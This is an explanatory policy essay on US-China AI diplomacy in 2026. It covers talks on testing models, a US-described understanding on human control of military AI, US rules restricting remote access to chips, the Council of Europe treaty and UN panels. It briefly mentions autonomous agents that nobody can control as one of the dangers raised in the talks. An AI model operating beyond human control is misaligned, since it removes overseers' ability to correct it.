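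Bessent later said he expected the two sides to use the talks to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Yeni Şafak reports that he also mentioned autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. Both governments would benefit from limiting those dangers, so cooperating on them is more like an assurance game than competing for military advantage is.

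Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also said that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This narrower limit might allow an AI system to choose a minor target by itself, which the first would forbid.

No written statement after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In November 2024, the White House stated in writing that Xi and President Biden had agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The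 new understanding covers far more weapons but is less well documented.

The Daily Jagran (2026) reports that Trump also told leaders of Asian and Pacific countries in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it. China says it wants the United Nations to play a central role in governing AI.

Meanwhile, the United States tightened its chip controls. The rule on rented chips came out on 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). Remote access to chips could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, according to an Institute for Progress estimate cited in Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

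The rule extends beyond China, requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a high risk of diversion. Chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation if a data centre starts renting them to Chinese companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, the supplier is presumed to know that the use is forbidden, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The United States could also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, a penalty similar to the Montreal Protocol's, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

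| Step in 2026 | Is it binding? | Can the other side check it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | No | Yes, it knows whether meetings happen |
| Incident channel | Both governments announced it, but neither described any penalty for silence | Partly, if an incident has effects abroad |
| Human involvement in military decisions | No, and only the US described it as an agreement | Hardly, because weapons can look the same with or without a human in charge |
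| Rule on rented chips | Yes, under US law, without China's consent | US officials can check customer records, but companies may hide who owns them |

The only binding step is therefore one that the United States imposed on its own. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and Trump has said that Xi will attend (AiF, 2026, *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*). They still have to settle tariff cuts and a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). A wider G20 agreement on AI looks unlikely. Sources cited by Patrick (2026) in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* said that Washington had cut back the summit's agenda.

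### Conventions and UN bodies

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. It requires governments to ensure that AI is used in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The EU, Britain and the United States signed it, but the treaty binds only those that ratify it. China has not signed. Governments may also exempt activities that protect national security, so the treaty does little to limit a military race.

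The UN General Assembly agreed in August 2025 to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular dialogue among governments. Neither can impose rules, but the panel could help if it gave rival governments the same evidence about what AI can do, because a shared view of the danger makes an assurance game possible.

### Do deals between leaders count as public control?

A president can agree on an incident channel in days, while a treaty can take years. Early agreements can also lead to law. Nixon renounced biological weapons five years before the Senate approved the treaty that banned them.

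The deals of 2026 have not reached that stage. Voters cannot read the military understanding, courts cannot enforce it, and a later president could abandon it without telling anyone. Since 2023, US law has required the government to report important non-binding agreements to Congress, but that helps little if nobody wrote the agreement down.

Leaders can also use such talks to avoid limits. Before the September summit, Trump pointed to China's position to support his wish not to regulate AI. If each leader can cite the other's inaction as a reason to do nothing, both can use their understanding to resist domestic demands for regulation.

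Governments may also trade AI safety for other things they want. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the AI dialogue as part of their countries' trade talks, according to Global Times. When officials argued over why the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict a company suspected of diverting chips, Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with China, ETV Bharat reports. The public had no say in whether good relations with China justified the delay.

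Even the binding chip rule rests partly on executive power. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department had supported a bill to give it authority over rented computing power, but issued the rule before the bill became law. Still, the public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027 and companies can challenge it in court, so it is much closer to public control than a private understanding in Shenzhen.

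Congress could strengthen that control. Three House committee chairmen want to add four chip bills, including the one on remote access, to the annual defence bill, according to National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China’s remote access*. Congress could also require the administration to publish any AI agreement with China and report whether both sides keep it. A formal treaty would need two-thirds of the Senate, but Congress can approve other international agreements by ordinary legislation. A law that limited American AI training once China did the same would let legislators set the terms before the president negotiated and give the president a definite offer to make.
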